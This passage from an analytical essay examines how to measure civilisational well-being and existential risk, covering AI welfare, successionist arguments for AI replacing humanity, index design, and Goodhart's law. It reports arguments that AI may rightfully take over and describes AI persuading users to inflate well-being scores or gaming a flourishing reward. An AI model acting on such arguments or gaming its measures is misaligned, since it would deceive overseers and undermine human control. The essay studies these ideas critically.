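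Animals raise a similar problem about weights. Greaves thinks humans have a greater capacity for well-being than members of most other species, which is a reason to count a hen for less than a person but not for nothing. Suppose each of the 10,000 islanders has a welfare of 1, and they keep 100,000 hens in cages. The island scores 5,000 if each hen's misery counts as −0.05, but −5,000 if it counts as −0.15. A negative score implies that it would be better if all the people and hens painlessly vanished. Some writers believe that early human extinction would be good on balance because of what people do to other species. But if the official leaves the hens out, the islanders could make the cages twice as cruel without changing the score.

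Nobody knows whether AI systems have any welfare to count. If an AI could suffer, people would have duties towards it, and *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) reports the argument that ignoring its sentience would repeat the past exploitation of sentient beings without rights. In the survey *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), AI researchers and the public gave similar estimates, both above 50%, of the chance that AI systems would have subjective experience by 2100. These estimates are opinions, since nobody yet knows how to test for subjective experience in AI.

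The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued in 2010 that people should not build machines to which they would have moral obligations. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) explains that she thinks such machines would divert resources from those who already matter morally and could dehumanise real people. She also fears that manufacturers could avoid responsibility for a machine that had the status of a person. This is good advice about what to build, but it does not help an analyst score a world where such machines already exist.

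Unlike hens, programs are easy to copy. If a contented program counted as much as a person, the man who owned the second island's machines could run a million copies and let the islanders starve, and the score would still rise. If programs could suffer but never counted, he could torture a million of them without lowering the score. Both mistakes could be large, so an official would do better to record the possible welfare of machines separately from the islanders'.

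### The case for handing over to machines

Under most of the definitions in the table, machines could replace humanity without this necessarily counting as a catastrophe. Successionists go further and consider replacement acceptable or good. *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, a 2017 paper in *Bioethics* by the philosopher Derek Shiller, argues that people have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if doing so requires comparatively little sacrifice. Shiller expects that people may soon be able to make artificial creatures with whatever traits they choose. He therefore concludes that "we should engineer our extinction" and leave the planet's resources to creatures with better lives.

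Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by rewards), gave a different argument in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that nobody runs the world on behalf of all humanity, and that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level. The most intelligent beings would then gain resources and power over time. Sutton concludes that succession to AI, or to people enhanced by AI, is inevitable. He also thinks that "we should be proud that we are giving rise to this great transition", which he compares to the formation of stars and the origin of life.

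Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly took a similar position in 2015. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* reports that the physicist Max Tegmark remembered him calling digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. In September 2025 the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella held an invitation-only symposium in New York about building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) recounts that when a former congressman told the audience that AI should be a tool for human flourishing, Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with that view.

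Sutton accepts that succession may not be good even if it is inevitable. His last step is also doubtful, since the most intelligent people do not usually have the most power. Patel accepted all four steps but did not think that calling AIs our offspring should reassure anyone. He said that the Nazis were human too, and that people would worry about handing power to a future generation of them. He compared designing AI to raising children, whom parents try to make honest without planning their careers. Sutton agreed with much of this and added that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. That is a large concession, because by that standard it would be wrong for some people to engineer everyone else's extinction.

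*Should The Future Be Human?* asks what AI successors would need for people to accept them. Its criteria include consciousness, a society of distinct individuals, and interests such as art and philosophy. Any machine with a goal might study physics because physics is useful, but it might not care about music. If the successors weren't conscious, Shiller's argument would fail on its own terms, because there would be nobody to enjoy the better lives.

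Others would object even if the successors were happy. *Why I am not a successionist* favours human descendants spreading over the planets, even if they do so more slowly and with less total welfare, though it would accept a worthy AI successor if human extinction were nearly inevitable. A mother who refused to exchange her son for a happier boy would be partial in the same way, and few people would think she had made a mistake. Shiller could reply that people have also been partial to their own race, and were wrong to be. So the disagreement depends partly on whether loyalty to humanity is more like a parent's love or racial prejudice.

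*Alignment and succession* makes it harder to stay neutral about whose values count. If everyone is entitled to pursue their own desires, then AI researchers are entitled to build a powerful AI, and the AI is entitled to take over if it wants to. But anyone who argues that happiness is what gives the universe value faces the objection that machines could have more of it. Someone who cares about her own descendants avoids both problems, because machines can't outdo them at being her descendants.

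Succession might not require humanity to die out. *A case against successionism for galaxy brain gavin* distinguishes a weaker form, in which AI dominates people but leaves them alive. Shiller's argument for engineering human extinction depends on a shortage of resources, which is plausible on one planet. If machines could settle the galaxy, they would lose almost nothing by leaving the Earth to people, and the argument would be much weaker.

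*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that successionist ideas will spread because they relieve the discomfort of thinking about AI's dangers. This may explain their appeal, but it doesn't show that they are false.

### Whose definition it is

In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that even the standard definition of existential risk expresses the values of a small minority. They call the outlook behind it the "Techno-Utopian Approach". It combines the total view with transhumanism, which values exploring ways of living beyond present human biology, and strong longtermism, which holds that the most important effects of our choices are often on the far future.

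Cremer and Kemp trace the definition to Bostrom. In his typology, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it never reaches "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of productivity and control over nature. Both a humanity that lives sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technical progress and one that dies in a nuclear war would meet this definition. Cremer and Kemp expect many people to find it strange to treat the two as morally equivalent.

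As evidence that such values are rare, they cite a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the wider family of theories that includes the total view. Since philosophers don't agree on a moral theory, this kind of evidence would count against almost any of them. They also cite a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, in which 90% of the 760 respondents were men. That survey shows who joined the association, but not how many other people would accept its ideas.

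Cremer and Kemp think it is dangerous to let one small group's values determine which risks everybody takes, especially when billionaires fund the field and its researchers advise governments. Their argument does not depend on unpopular views being false. Newer definitions leave "value" and "potential" open, but Cremer and Kemp think this can hide the assumptions without removing them. Leaving the terms open also causes confusion. Journalists have repeatedly reported Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction, although he distinguishes the two.

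One proposal is to study what might kill people separately from the questions of whether extinction is bad and which kinds of society are good. A virologist could then estimate the chance of a pandemic without first deciding whether humanity should settle space.

One reply is that people do not need unusual values to worry about existential risk, as Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit argument suggests. Cremer and Kemp largely agree about extinction, which they think most people would want to avoid. Their objection is much stronger against the claim that stagnation is an existential catastrophe, because that claim depends on wanting a particular kind of future.

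Separating facts from values also has limits, since researchers still have to choose what to count. Greaves doubts that a definition free of value terms would help much. People with different values would either disagree about which events were catastrophes, or agree about that and disagree about how bad the events were. She does not think either disagreement is clearly better for discussion.

### The dispute over maxipok

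Bostrom's "maxipok" rule seems to require less agreement about values. Under this rule, people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Rival governments might agree to avoid such a catastrophe even if they could never agree on the best way to run the world.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues against the rule with a hypothetical case. Terrorists with biological weapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but would permanently make life more authoritarian and less diverse, reducing the value of the future by 5%. If the future is worth 100 without the world government, its expected value is 0.99 × 100, or 99. With the government, it is 95. The change has two parts:

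(1 − 0.99) × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = 1 − 5 = −4

The first part is the gain from preventing extinction, and the second is the loss from making the surviving world worse. Maxipok counts only the first, so it recommends the world government even though the total change is negative.

Maxipok would work if almost all possible futures were either nearly worthless or nearly ideal, a condition *Beyond Existential Risk* calls "Dichotomy". One argument for Dichotomy is that any reasonably good society will keep improving until it is close to ideal. But an immortal dictator might learn what was good and not care. Another is that very rich people run out of selfish uses for their money and spend the rest on moral aims. Those aims could be mistaken, though, and the money might go to building endless temples.

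Dichotomy might also hold if value has a ceiling that most decent futures come close to. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and wonderfully happy people, with hardly any suffering among animals. Most of us would not trade it for a gamble with a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction.

On the total view without a ceiling, however, the same utopia could be an existential catastrophe. *Democratising Risk* reports Bostrom's estimate that our part of the universe could support 10^38 simulated conscious beings per century. If their lives were as good as ours and that future had even a one-in-a-million chance, settling permanently for a hundred billion people would lose nearly all the expected value. So two people who both follow maxipok can disagree about whether this utopia is an "OK" outcome.

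MacAskill (2025), in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, likewise argues that if humanity survives, it will probably achieve only a small fraction of what it could have. He wants people to work on improving the future as well as on ensuring survival. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* questions the shift away from extinction, saying that few people have explained it in writing and that its causes may be partly social.

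Bostrom also offered maxipok as a rule of thumb, which one counterexample does not refute. Critics would need to show that another rule works better in practice. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests spreading power among several institutions, adding clauses that require governments to renew important treaties, and encouraging moral reflection before anyone makes permanent decisions. These suggestions are sensible, but their success is much harder to judge than whether humanity has survived.

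### Wants, informed wants and what is good for people

An assessor could judge how well people's lives go by what they want now, what they would want if they were better informed, or what is good for them whatever they want. Suppose nobody has told the islanders about the storm, and they reject the sea wall because they want to keep their fields. If they knew about the storm, they would want the wall, and it would be good for them either way. An old fisherman might know exactly how dangerous the low ground is and still refuse to leave the house where he was born. His present and informed wants both favour staying, but a doctor who cared only about his survival would move him.

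Officials can at least ask people what they want now, but people may not know the facts or may have learned to expect little, as perhaps the widows near Calcutta had. Inferring what people want from their behaviour is no more reliable. In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) describes the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's study of cockfights in Bali, where men sometimes bet much of a year's income, at even odds, on a bird that would probably lose. Someone who saw only the bets might conclude that the men wanted to win money and were bad at betting. Geertz found that they were showing loyalty to their allies and saving face.

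Using informed wants corrects for ignorance, but nobody can observe them. An official who asks what the islanders would want if they knew more may just attribute his own opinions to them. Ord has proposed a version for all of humanity, the "Long Reflection", in which people would first reduce existential risk to a low level and then take their time discussing what future to aim for. Cremer and Kemp object that people can't identify threats to their potential before deciding what that potential is. They accept that some dangers, such as an asteroid strike, would rule out many plausibly good futures. But Bostrom has considered extreme surveillance as a protection against existential threats, and people could disagree about whether such surveillance would make them safe or create a dystopia.

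A standard based on what is good for people can cover babies, who have no informed opinions, and adults who have adapted to poverty. But it also lets experts impose a narrow idea of the good. Schmer-Galunder gives the example of German foresters in the eighteenth century, who planted timber trees at regular intervals and cleared away the undergrowth. The forests produced more wood, but they were more vulnerable to storms and disease, and the soil deteriorated. The full damage became visible only after several generations. An official who thinks people want the wrong things should first find out what they know and why they want those things, because he may have missed something.

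### Asking people

Researchers can ask people to make trade-offs instead of asking how satisfied they are. In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2014), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues listed 136 aspects of well-being and asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between pairs of options that improved some aspects and worsened others. If most people choose better health over more exciting lives, for example, the researchers can infer that health deserves more weight. Family, health, security, freedom and moral values received high weights, along with happiness and life satisfaction. When people chose between policies for the whole country, they also cared about political rights and compassion for those who struggle.

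This gives ordinary people a say in the weights, but the researchers still choose what goes on the list. Someone's preference for more freedom next year also reveals little about how they would weigh extinction against stagnation.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked about extinction directly in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They described three outcomes to people in Britain and the United States: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Most people ranked them in that order, from best to worst, but fewer than a quarter thought the difference between 80% and everybody was greater than the difference between nobody and 80%. When the researchers told people that humanity would otherwise reach a very long and good future, about three-quarters thought so.

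The survey answers might show that people value the long-term future once they think about it, or only that they respond to a cheerful description. *Democratising Risk* cautiously concludes that agreement between the public and researchers in this field depends heavily on how the survey question is framed.

Polls about advanced AI are less precise. The polling firm Public First found that only 23% of Americans thought trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea, while 44% had not known that leading AI companies were trying to. In the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, two-thirds of adults thought advanced AI was likely to cause "significant harm to humanity" without proper safeguards. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, and the question assumed that the safeguards were missing. Both results suggest the public is wary, but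 neither shows how people would judge conscious successors who treated them well.

Citizens' assemblies come closer to measuring informed wants. Organisers choose members by lottery to resemble the population, give them time with experts and campaigners, and then ask them to vote. Ireland's assembly of 2016 to 2018 had 99 members and a chair. After five weekends on abortion, 64% voted to allow it without restriction as to reasons, at least early in pregnancy. In a referendum the year after that vote, 66% of voters chose to repeal the constitutional ban. The two votes were on different questions, but the assembly had given politicians a fair idea of what the public would accept.

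In 2021 about 100 people from around the world took part in a Global Assembly on climate change, so an assembly on civilisational health would be possible. Its organisers would have to choose the experts, and those experts could bias the result. Choosing members by lottery would also leave out people who haven't been born yet.

### When people's wants change

If a measure records only what people want now, it may make moral change look like decline. Suppose the islanders' grandparents gave obedience to elders a weight of 80% and freedom to choose a spouse 20%. In their day, obedience scored 90 and freedom 20, for a total of 76. Their grandchildren have swapped the weights and changed the customs, so obedience now scores 30 and freedom 90. The island's total has fallen from 76 to 42 by the grandparents' weights but risen from 34 to 78 by the grandchildren's.

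An official could update the weights whenever people's wants changed. The score would then move only from 76 to 78, but it could hardly show that anything had gone wrong with the wants themselves, for example if AI systems had shaped them, a risk *Memetic Capture* describes.

To distinguish moral change from manipulation, he could look at how people changed their minds. If the islanders argued about marriage for forty years, and families who preferred the old custom could keep it, he has little reason to call the result a decline. He would have more reason if the owner of the machines had closed the school and given every child the same AI tutor, with nobody to argue against it.

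Sutton's condition that change should be voluntary captures part of this difference, but it depends on who has to consent. Slaveholders did not usually give up their slaves willingly. A survey of voters in a slave state in 1850 would probably have counted abolition as a loss, because the people with the most to gain from it had no vote.

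## Combining indicators into a measure that can be used

An official who had settled whose lives count on the island, and whose judgement to trust about them, would still have only figures in different units, such as years of life, answers out of 10 and tonnes of grain. To turn them into a score a government can act on, she has to choose indicators, put them on one scale, weight them, combine them, and decide how low the result can fall before someone acts. Statisticians usually do this work, but every step involves a judgement about what matters.

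### Choosing indicators

*Counting What Counts* (2026), by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, shows how much the choice of indicators depends on what countries already collect. UN member states had asked for a small set of indicators to complement GDP, and the secretary-general appointed the group, made up of economists and statisticians, to propose one. The group proposed 31 indicators. Five cover peace, human rights and respect for the planet, 14 how people live now, and six inequality and poverty. The other six cover the stocks that future well-being depends on, such as buildings, skills, trust and soil.

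The group took almost half of its indicators from the Sustainable Development Goals, which UN members adopted in 2015. This makes the list easy to adopt but biases it towards things that are easy to count. For example, the only indicator of social cohesion among those for how people live now is the share of people who felt lonely for much of the previous day, though the group accepts that cohesion involves more than this.

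None of the 31 indicators shows whether people can remove their government. During the group's consultations, many participants warned against politically sensitive indicators, which may partly explain the gap. The island with a single owner would still stand out, because the richest 1% would hold nearly all the wealth. But if a ruling council held the machines in the name of the state, that warning sign could disappear even though the islanders would have no more say than before.

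The list also has no indicator for the danger of a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. It includes deaths in conflict, but those show only wars that have already started. The group's framework includes resilience, though the group calls it "notoriously difficult to measure" and wants more work on it.

### Putting everything on one scale

The UN Development Programme has published the Human Development Index (HDI) since 1990. Its statisticians convert each indicator of health, education and income to a score between 0 and 1:

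score = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

Life expectancy is scored between a minimum of 20 years and a maximum of 85, so a country with a life expectancy of 72 scores (72 − 20)/(85 − 20), or 0.80. The education score averages a score for the years of schooling adults have had (out of 15) and a score for the years a child starting school can expect (out of 18). If both are two-thirds, the country scores 0.67 for education.

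The statisticians take the logarithm of income per head, then scale it from 0 at $100 to 1 at $75,000, so an income of $10,000 scores 0.70. As with Jones's logarithmic utility, each doubling of income counts equally, which reflects a judgement that an extra dollar matters less to the rich. Capping the scale at $75,000 reflects a stronger judgement, that income above that level does not matter at all.

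The end points affect the result more than they seem to. The UN Development Programme justifies the minimum of 20 years by pointing out that no country had a lower life expectancy in the twentieth century. With a minimum of 50, the same country would score 0.63 for health instead of 0.80. Each extra year of life expectancy would also add 1/35 to its score instead of 1/65, so health would count for almost twice as much with no change in its weight.

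An analyst can avoid choosing end points by scoring each country on its rank or its distance from the average. But then a decline that affected every country equally would not change any score, which is the same problem Boorse's definition of health has with a single global civilisation. Fixed end points are better for this purpose, if someone is willing to defend them.

They are harder to defend for human influence. An inspector could time how long a council takes to get its housing service running without AI, but she would still have to decide whether a score of zero means a month, a year or never.

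### Choosing the weights

Suppose a country scores 0.6 for welfare, 0.6 for human influence and 0.3 for output. Its companies and ministries then hand most of their work to AI, and the scores become 0.4, 0.2 and 1.0. If all three have equal weights, the average rises from 0.50 to 0.53. If output has a weight of 25%, and welfare and influence share the rest equally, the average falls from 0.525 to 0.475. With the rest shared this way, the average rises only if output's weight is above 30%, so two analysts who had the same data but chose weights of 25% and 33% could disagree about whether the country had become healthier.

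The HDI weights its three components equally. This is easy to explain, but the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP calls it "essentially arbitrary", since nothing shows that one unit of health on the scale is worth one unit of education.

Statisticians can also calculate weights from the data, but this still involves a value judgement, which is harder to see. A common method, principal components analysis, finds the combination of indicators that captures the most variation between countries. It gives high weights to indicators that rise and fall together. If richer countries also had longer lives and better schools, while human influence followed no such pattern, influence would get a low weight. That would be perverse, because influence would add information that an analyst could not guess from the other indicators.

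Experts can set the weights instead, though their answers depend on who is invited and how the organisers phrase the question. Researchers can also infer weights from the public's trade-offs, as Benjamin and Heffetz did. The expert group notes that good estimates of these weights exist for life expectancy but not yet for several other parts of well-being. Until those estimates exist, an analyst should at least publish the range of weights for which her conclusion holds. In the example, readers would learn that the country counts as having improved only if output gets more than 30% of the weight.

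### What each rule lets output make up for

Designers also choose a rule for combining the scores. They can use the arithmetic mean (the ordinary average), the geometric mean (for three scores, the cube root of their product), or only the lowest score. The table applies these rules, with equal weights, to the country above and to a milder version of the same change.

| State | Welfare | Human influence | Output | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
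|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| After replacement | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| After milder replacement | 0.4 | 0.35 | 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.35 |

Under the arithmetic mean, a gain of 0.1 in output offsets a loss of 0.1 in anything else, however little of it is left. Output can rise by 0.7 before it reaches the top of its scale. If it did, welfare and influence could lose a combined 0.7 of their initial 1.2 without lowering the country's score.

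The geometric mean responds to proportional changes, so doubling output makes up for halving influence. In the second row, influence has fallen to a third of its old level and welfare to two-thirds, so output would have to rise to 4.5 times its old level to compensate. It has risen to only 3.3 times that level, which puts it at 1, the top of the scale. This ceiling is all that prevents output from fully offsetting the losses. If the designers had let output score 1.35, the country's overall score would have returned to its original level.

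The geometric mean also behaves oddly when a score is near zero. If any score is zero, the whole index is zero. A fall in influence from 0.02 to 0.01 lowers the index as much as halving output does, though the fall may only be an error in the data.

Using the minimum prevents high output from making up for a low score elsewhere, but it also ignores every score except the lowest. Output has the lowest score at the start, so a government that wanted to improve its result would pursue growth, even if that somewhat reduced welfare and influence.

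In the milder case, the country's score improves under all three rules even though its people have lost a third of their welfare and about two-fifths of their influence. Changing the rule wouldn't fix this, because the main mistake is to count output as an end in itself. When output benefits people, it already shows up in their welfare, and scoring it separately gives credit for output that benefits nobody.

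The UN's list avoids part of this mistake by using household income after tax instead of GDP. But it also includes the stock of machines, buildings and other produced capital as a sign of whether well-being can last. The loop of an automated mine, chip factory and data centre would raise that figure every year without supplying anything to people.

### The price of a year of life

Until 2010 the HDI was an arithmetic mean. Since then, its formula has been

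HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

The country with scores of 0.80, 0.67 and 0.70 gets 0.72 under either formula, because its scores are close together. The reform mattered more for countries with uneven scores. It was meant to stop a high income from fully making up for short lives or bad schools.

The economist Martin Ravallion found that the reform also affected how the HDI values longer life in poor countries. In *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2010), he calculated that one more year of life expectancy would offset a loss in annual income per head of about 51 cents in Zimbabwe and almost $9,000 in the richest countries, leaving the HDI unchanged.

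With today's end points, the price of a year of life is

price = y × ln(y / 100) / (L − 20)

where y is income per head and L is life expectancy. In a country with an income of $1,000 and a life expectancy of 60, the price is $58. In one with an income of $60,000 and a life expectancy of 80, it is about $6,400. An arithmetic mean with the same end points would put the price at about 10% of income everywhere, or $102 in the poor country and $6,100 in the rich one. So the geometric mean cuts the price by almost half in the poor country and raises it slightly in the rich one.

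This happens because the geometric mean is most sensitive to the lowest score, which in very poor countries is often income. A small gain in income then outweighs a large fall in life expectancy. In the poor country, 6% growth would make up for losing a year. Zimbabwe's price was so low because its income was barely above the minimum on the scale used at the time. Ravallion warned that a poor country whose health care was collapsing could still improve its HDI with a little growth.

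Jeni Klugman and colleagues, who had worked on the 2010 reform, replied that the HDI measures people's capabilities, and that nobody should read its trade-offs as the value of a life. That is a fair account of their intent, but a finance minister trying to raise the HDI would still face the same trade-off. Ravallion thought a different formula could have avoided most of the problem while still limiting how far one component can make up for another. The Life Quality Index at least makes its trade-off explicit, so people can debate it before they use the index.

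### Deciding when to act

The UN Development Programme sorts countries into four groups, with boundaries at Human Development Index (HDI) scores of 0.55, 0.70 and 0.80. These boundaries are useful for describing countries, but they don't show when a government should intervene. A government needs an alarm level for that, and choosing one means deciding how many false alarms to accept.

Suppose human influence in a country declines seriously in five years out of every hundred. An alarm set at a cautious level would catch 90% of those declines but also go off in 20% of the other years. An alarm set at a relaxed level would catch only half of them and go off in 2% of the other years. Over a century, the cautious level would catch two more declines and cause about 17 more false alarms. It is the better choice if missing a decline is at least nine times as bad as a false alarm. The percentages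 can come from data, but somebody has to judge how bad each mistake would be.

A slow decline can get past an alarm that responds only to sudden drops. If influence fell by 0.01 a year, an alarm set to detect a drop of 0.05 within a year would never go off, and after 40 years influence would have gone from 0.6 to 0.2. The government therefore also needs an alarm based on the level itself, set high enough to leave time for a response:

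alarm level = point of no return + yearly fall × (delay in the data + time needed to respond)

Suppose people cannot recover their influence once it falls below 0.2, and it is falling by 0.05 a year. If the data arrive three years late and a response takes two years, the alarm should go off at 0.45. With immediate data, 0.30 would be enough. A three-year delay is realistic, because the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP reports average delays of two to four years for several of its indicators. The point of no return is the weakest part of the calculation, since nobody knows where it lies for human influence or whether it is the same in every country.

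Choosing an indicator that changes early may help more than choosing the right alarm level. Schmer-Galunder recounts that the German foresters' way of growing timber was the world standard for a century, but by the time the forests were dying, foresters had to add fertiliser and artificially reintroduce birds and insects. An alarm based on timber would have gone off far too late, whereas an insect count or a soil test might have given decades of warning. For human influence, the number of trained staff who could still take over from an AI system may be a similarly early indicator.

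Some of the data do not exist. According to the expert group, only 18% of countries have figures on whether people were satisfied with their last experience of public services, and 26% on whether they feel safe walking alone after dark. Only a third of countries in conflict produce figures on conflict deaths. The group's biodiversity index stops in 2014, and its data on violence by partners cover nearly 80% of countries but only for 2018.

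These gaps can make a disaster look like an improvement. Suppose nine countries score 0.7 and a tenth scores 0.5, so the average is 0.68. War then reduces the tenth country's score to 0.2 and closes its statistical office. The true average falls to 0.65, but the average of the countries still reporting rises to 0.70. Anyone who combines national figures into a global score should therefore treat a missing report as a possible warning.

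### One number, many numbers or a set of floors

A dashboard displays the indicators side by side without combining them. Britain already has one. The Office for National Statistics' *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026) draws on 59 measures published annually and seven published quarterly. A dashboard would show a fall in influence from 0.6 to 0.2, whereas in a single index a rise in output could mask it.

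But a dashboard does not show whether a country is better or worse off overall. Readers have to weigh the indicators themselves, and a minister could talk about output and skip the rest. Participants in consultations held by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP warned that too much complexity might send people back to GDP, which has the advantage of being a single number. The group's members recommended developing a few headline numbers to go with their dashboard but could not agree on any.

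They did describe two possibilities. One takes household income per head and adjusts it for inequality, raising it in countries that are more equal than a fixed reference level and lowering it in the others. Suppose average income is $20,000 and the Gini index, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything), equals a reference level of 0.36. Income then rises tenfold, almost all of it for the owners of machines, and the Gini index reaches 0.96. With one simple adjustment, the headline number would be

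200,000 × (1 − 0.96) / (1 − 0.36) = 12,500

This is well below the original $20,000, so the measure would detect that kind of replacement when GDP would not. It would still give the same result for the islanders who own their machines together and for those who depend on one generous owner.

The other option is to subtract further amounts when a country falls short of a benchmark, such as the median country's level, in health, the environment or other areas. A fixed benchmark would be better, because a median recalculated each year would fall along with any decline that all countries shared.

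Minimum standards are an alternative to an index or a dashboard. The economist Kate Raworth presented the best-known set in 2012 as a doughnut. The inner edge is a social foundation, which in her 2017 version has twelve parts, including food, health, housing and political voice. The outer edge is an ecological ceiling of nine environmental limits, such as those on climate change and species loss. A society does well if everyone is above the foundation and the society as a whole stays below the ceiling.

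In the doughnut, extra output cannot make up for hunger or a lack of political voice, and it has no value of its own once everybody has enough. The thresholds are difficult to set. In 2018 Daniel O'Neill and colleagues applied similar standards to about 150 countries and found none that met its people's basic needs at a sustainable level of resource use. Unlike the World Health Organization's "complete" well-being, a test that every country fails can still be useful if it records how far each country misses each standard.

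Floors also miss losses above them. If the floor for influence were 0.3, the fall from 0.6 to 0.35 in the milder case would not breach it. For risk management, it is probably most practical to set floors for survival, welfare and influence, track the trend above each floor on a dashboard, and use a single index only as a summary. Whatever the arrangement, someone still has to decide what to do when a government can't keep all three above their floors.

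### When a measure becomes a target

All these designs assume that the indicators will still measure the same thing once people use them. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once policymakers rely on it for control. He was writing about the money supply, but people now usually quote a broader version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

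In the early 2000s, for example, the government told English hospitals to deal with emergency patients within four hours of arrival. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood described in 2006 how some patients had to wait in ambulances outside until the hospital was confident of meeting the target, because the clock started only when they came in. Those ambulances could not help anyone else while they waited. Reported waiting times improved a great deal, and some of that improvement was real, but nobody could tell from the figures alone how much.

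The World Bank used to rank countries by how easy it was to do business in them, and governments competed to move up. In 2021 the Bank abandoned the ranking after investigators reported that staff, under pressure from senior managers, had altered China's data. The changes kept China in 78th place in the 2018 edition when it should have been 85th.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways targets fail. In the "regressional" variant, scores depend partly on luck, so choosing the highest scores partly means choosing the luckiest. If a government copied the ten towns with the highest life satisfaction out of a thousand, some would have had an unusually good year, and their scores would drop in the next survey.

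The "extremal" variant occurs when a pattern that holds in ordinary conditions breaks down in extreme ones. GDP has been a fair guide to welfare in economies that need workers and customers, but it may not be one in an economy ten times larger that needs neither, even if nobody cheats.

In the "causal" variant, people change an indicator that is correlated with the outcome they want but does not cause it. Confidence in the civil service, for example, is one of the UN's 31 indicators. Well-run countries may have more of it, but an advertising campaign that raised confidence would not make the civil service better.

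The hospitals and the business ranking are closest to the "adversarial" variant, in which someone with other aims manipulates the measure. Capable AI systems could make such manipulation much worse. A company using AI to raise its users' reported well-being might find it easiest to have the AI persuade them to give higher answers. The concern in *Memetic Capture* about AI shaping people's preferences would then apply to the measure itself.

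These failures need different remedies. Repeating a survey reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't stop a government from coaching the people who answer it. Unannounced tests, such as asking a council to run a service without AI in a week it did not choose, are more useful against manipulation. Keeping some indicators out of decisions about budgets and bonuses also helps, because then nobody gains by distorting them. But an indicator that nobody acts on is of little use, so using a measure at all means accepting some loss of accuracy.

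### What the current proposals have tested

The UN's work is the furthest advanced politically. The United Nations (2026) reports that governments received the expert group's proposals in May, and that more than 160 organisations and governments then commented on them. Talks resumed in November to negotiate a General Assembly resolution. Governments still disagree about whether to have no headline numbers, a few, or a single index. Many have raised concerns about missing data and the cost of collecting more.

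Countries have been collecting many of the 31 indicators for years, and Mexico has matched 21 of them to its own statistics. This shows that the dashboard is partly feasible, but not that it works. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP itself says that earlier alternatives to GDP had limited influence on policy. It thinks such measures last longer when governments build them into budgets, as Ireland and New Zealand have done.

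The group reports no test of whether its indicators would have given warning of past crises. Such a test would take fairly little work, and the HDI's record in Tunisia shows why it would be worthwhile. In November 2010 the UN's *Human Development Report* named Tunisia among the ten countries that had made the most progress since 1970, given where they started. Protests began there the next month and brought down the government in January. The HDI correctly captured Tunisia's improvements in health and schooling, but it had no component for whether people could change how they were governed. The new dashboard has no direct measure of this either.

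A newer proposal is aimed specifically at economies transformed by AI. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, divide flourishing into physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. They combine the six as a weighted arithmetic mean, F, and define the "Return on Flourishing" of a project as

RoF = change in F / resources invested

They mean this to complement financial return. But a ratio can mislead when projects differ in size. A scheme that costs £1 million and raises F by 1 point has twice the return of one that costs £10 million and raises it by 5, but the larger scheme does more good and might well be the better choice for a government that had the money.

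An arithmetic mean would also let financial gains make up for loneliness, so Ruan and colleagues add safeguards. A company should normally expand its use of an AI system only if the overall return is positive, no important dimension falls below an agreed floor, and no group of people suffers an unacceptable loss. The result should also hold up under different weights and assumptions, and the system should do at least as well as the feasible alternatives. These rules would deal with much of the problem shown in the earlier table, provided the company does not set the floors itself, and Ruan and colleagues want affected people to help set them.

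To show how the rules might work, they describe an imaginary company that introduces AI into about 2,000 jobs over twelve months. Output rises by 15% and errors fall by 12%, but workers lose autonomy, financial security and meaning in their work. This would count as a success in an ordinary business case, but under the proposed rules the company would have to redesign the jobs, for example by guaranteeing retraining, and then measure again.

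All these figures are hypothetical. Ruan and colleagues say that nobody has validated the framework in a field trial and that the weights have no empirical basis yet. The closest test they cite is a benchmark by Hilliard and colleagues, which scored 28 AI models' answers on seven aspects of flourishing and combined the scores with a geometric mean. The benchmark can assess whether a chatbot gives good advice about friendship, for example, but it doesn't measure whether users end up with more friends.

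Ruan and colleagues also suggest building F into the objectives of AI systems, and giving it nearly all the weight once AI has made goods abundant, but they say F is not ready to serve as an AI's reward by itself. Goodhart's law justifies this caution, since a system that pursued F would look for the easiest way to raise its indicators.

They recommend real trials in companies, with measurements before and after and a comparison group. Such trials could show whether a particular use of AI harms the people who work with it. They would be much less informative about gradual disempowerment, because that can result from many decisions that each look harmless. If every company in a country passed its trial, retrained its staff and then hired nobody to replace those who retired, the government could still end up with hardly any taxpayers who work.
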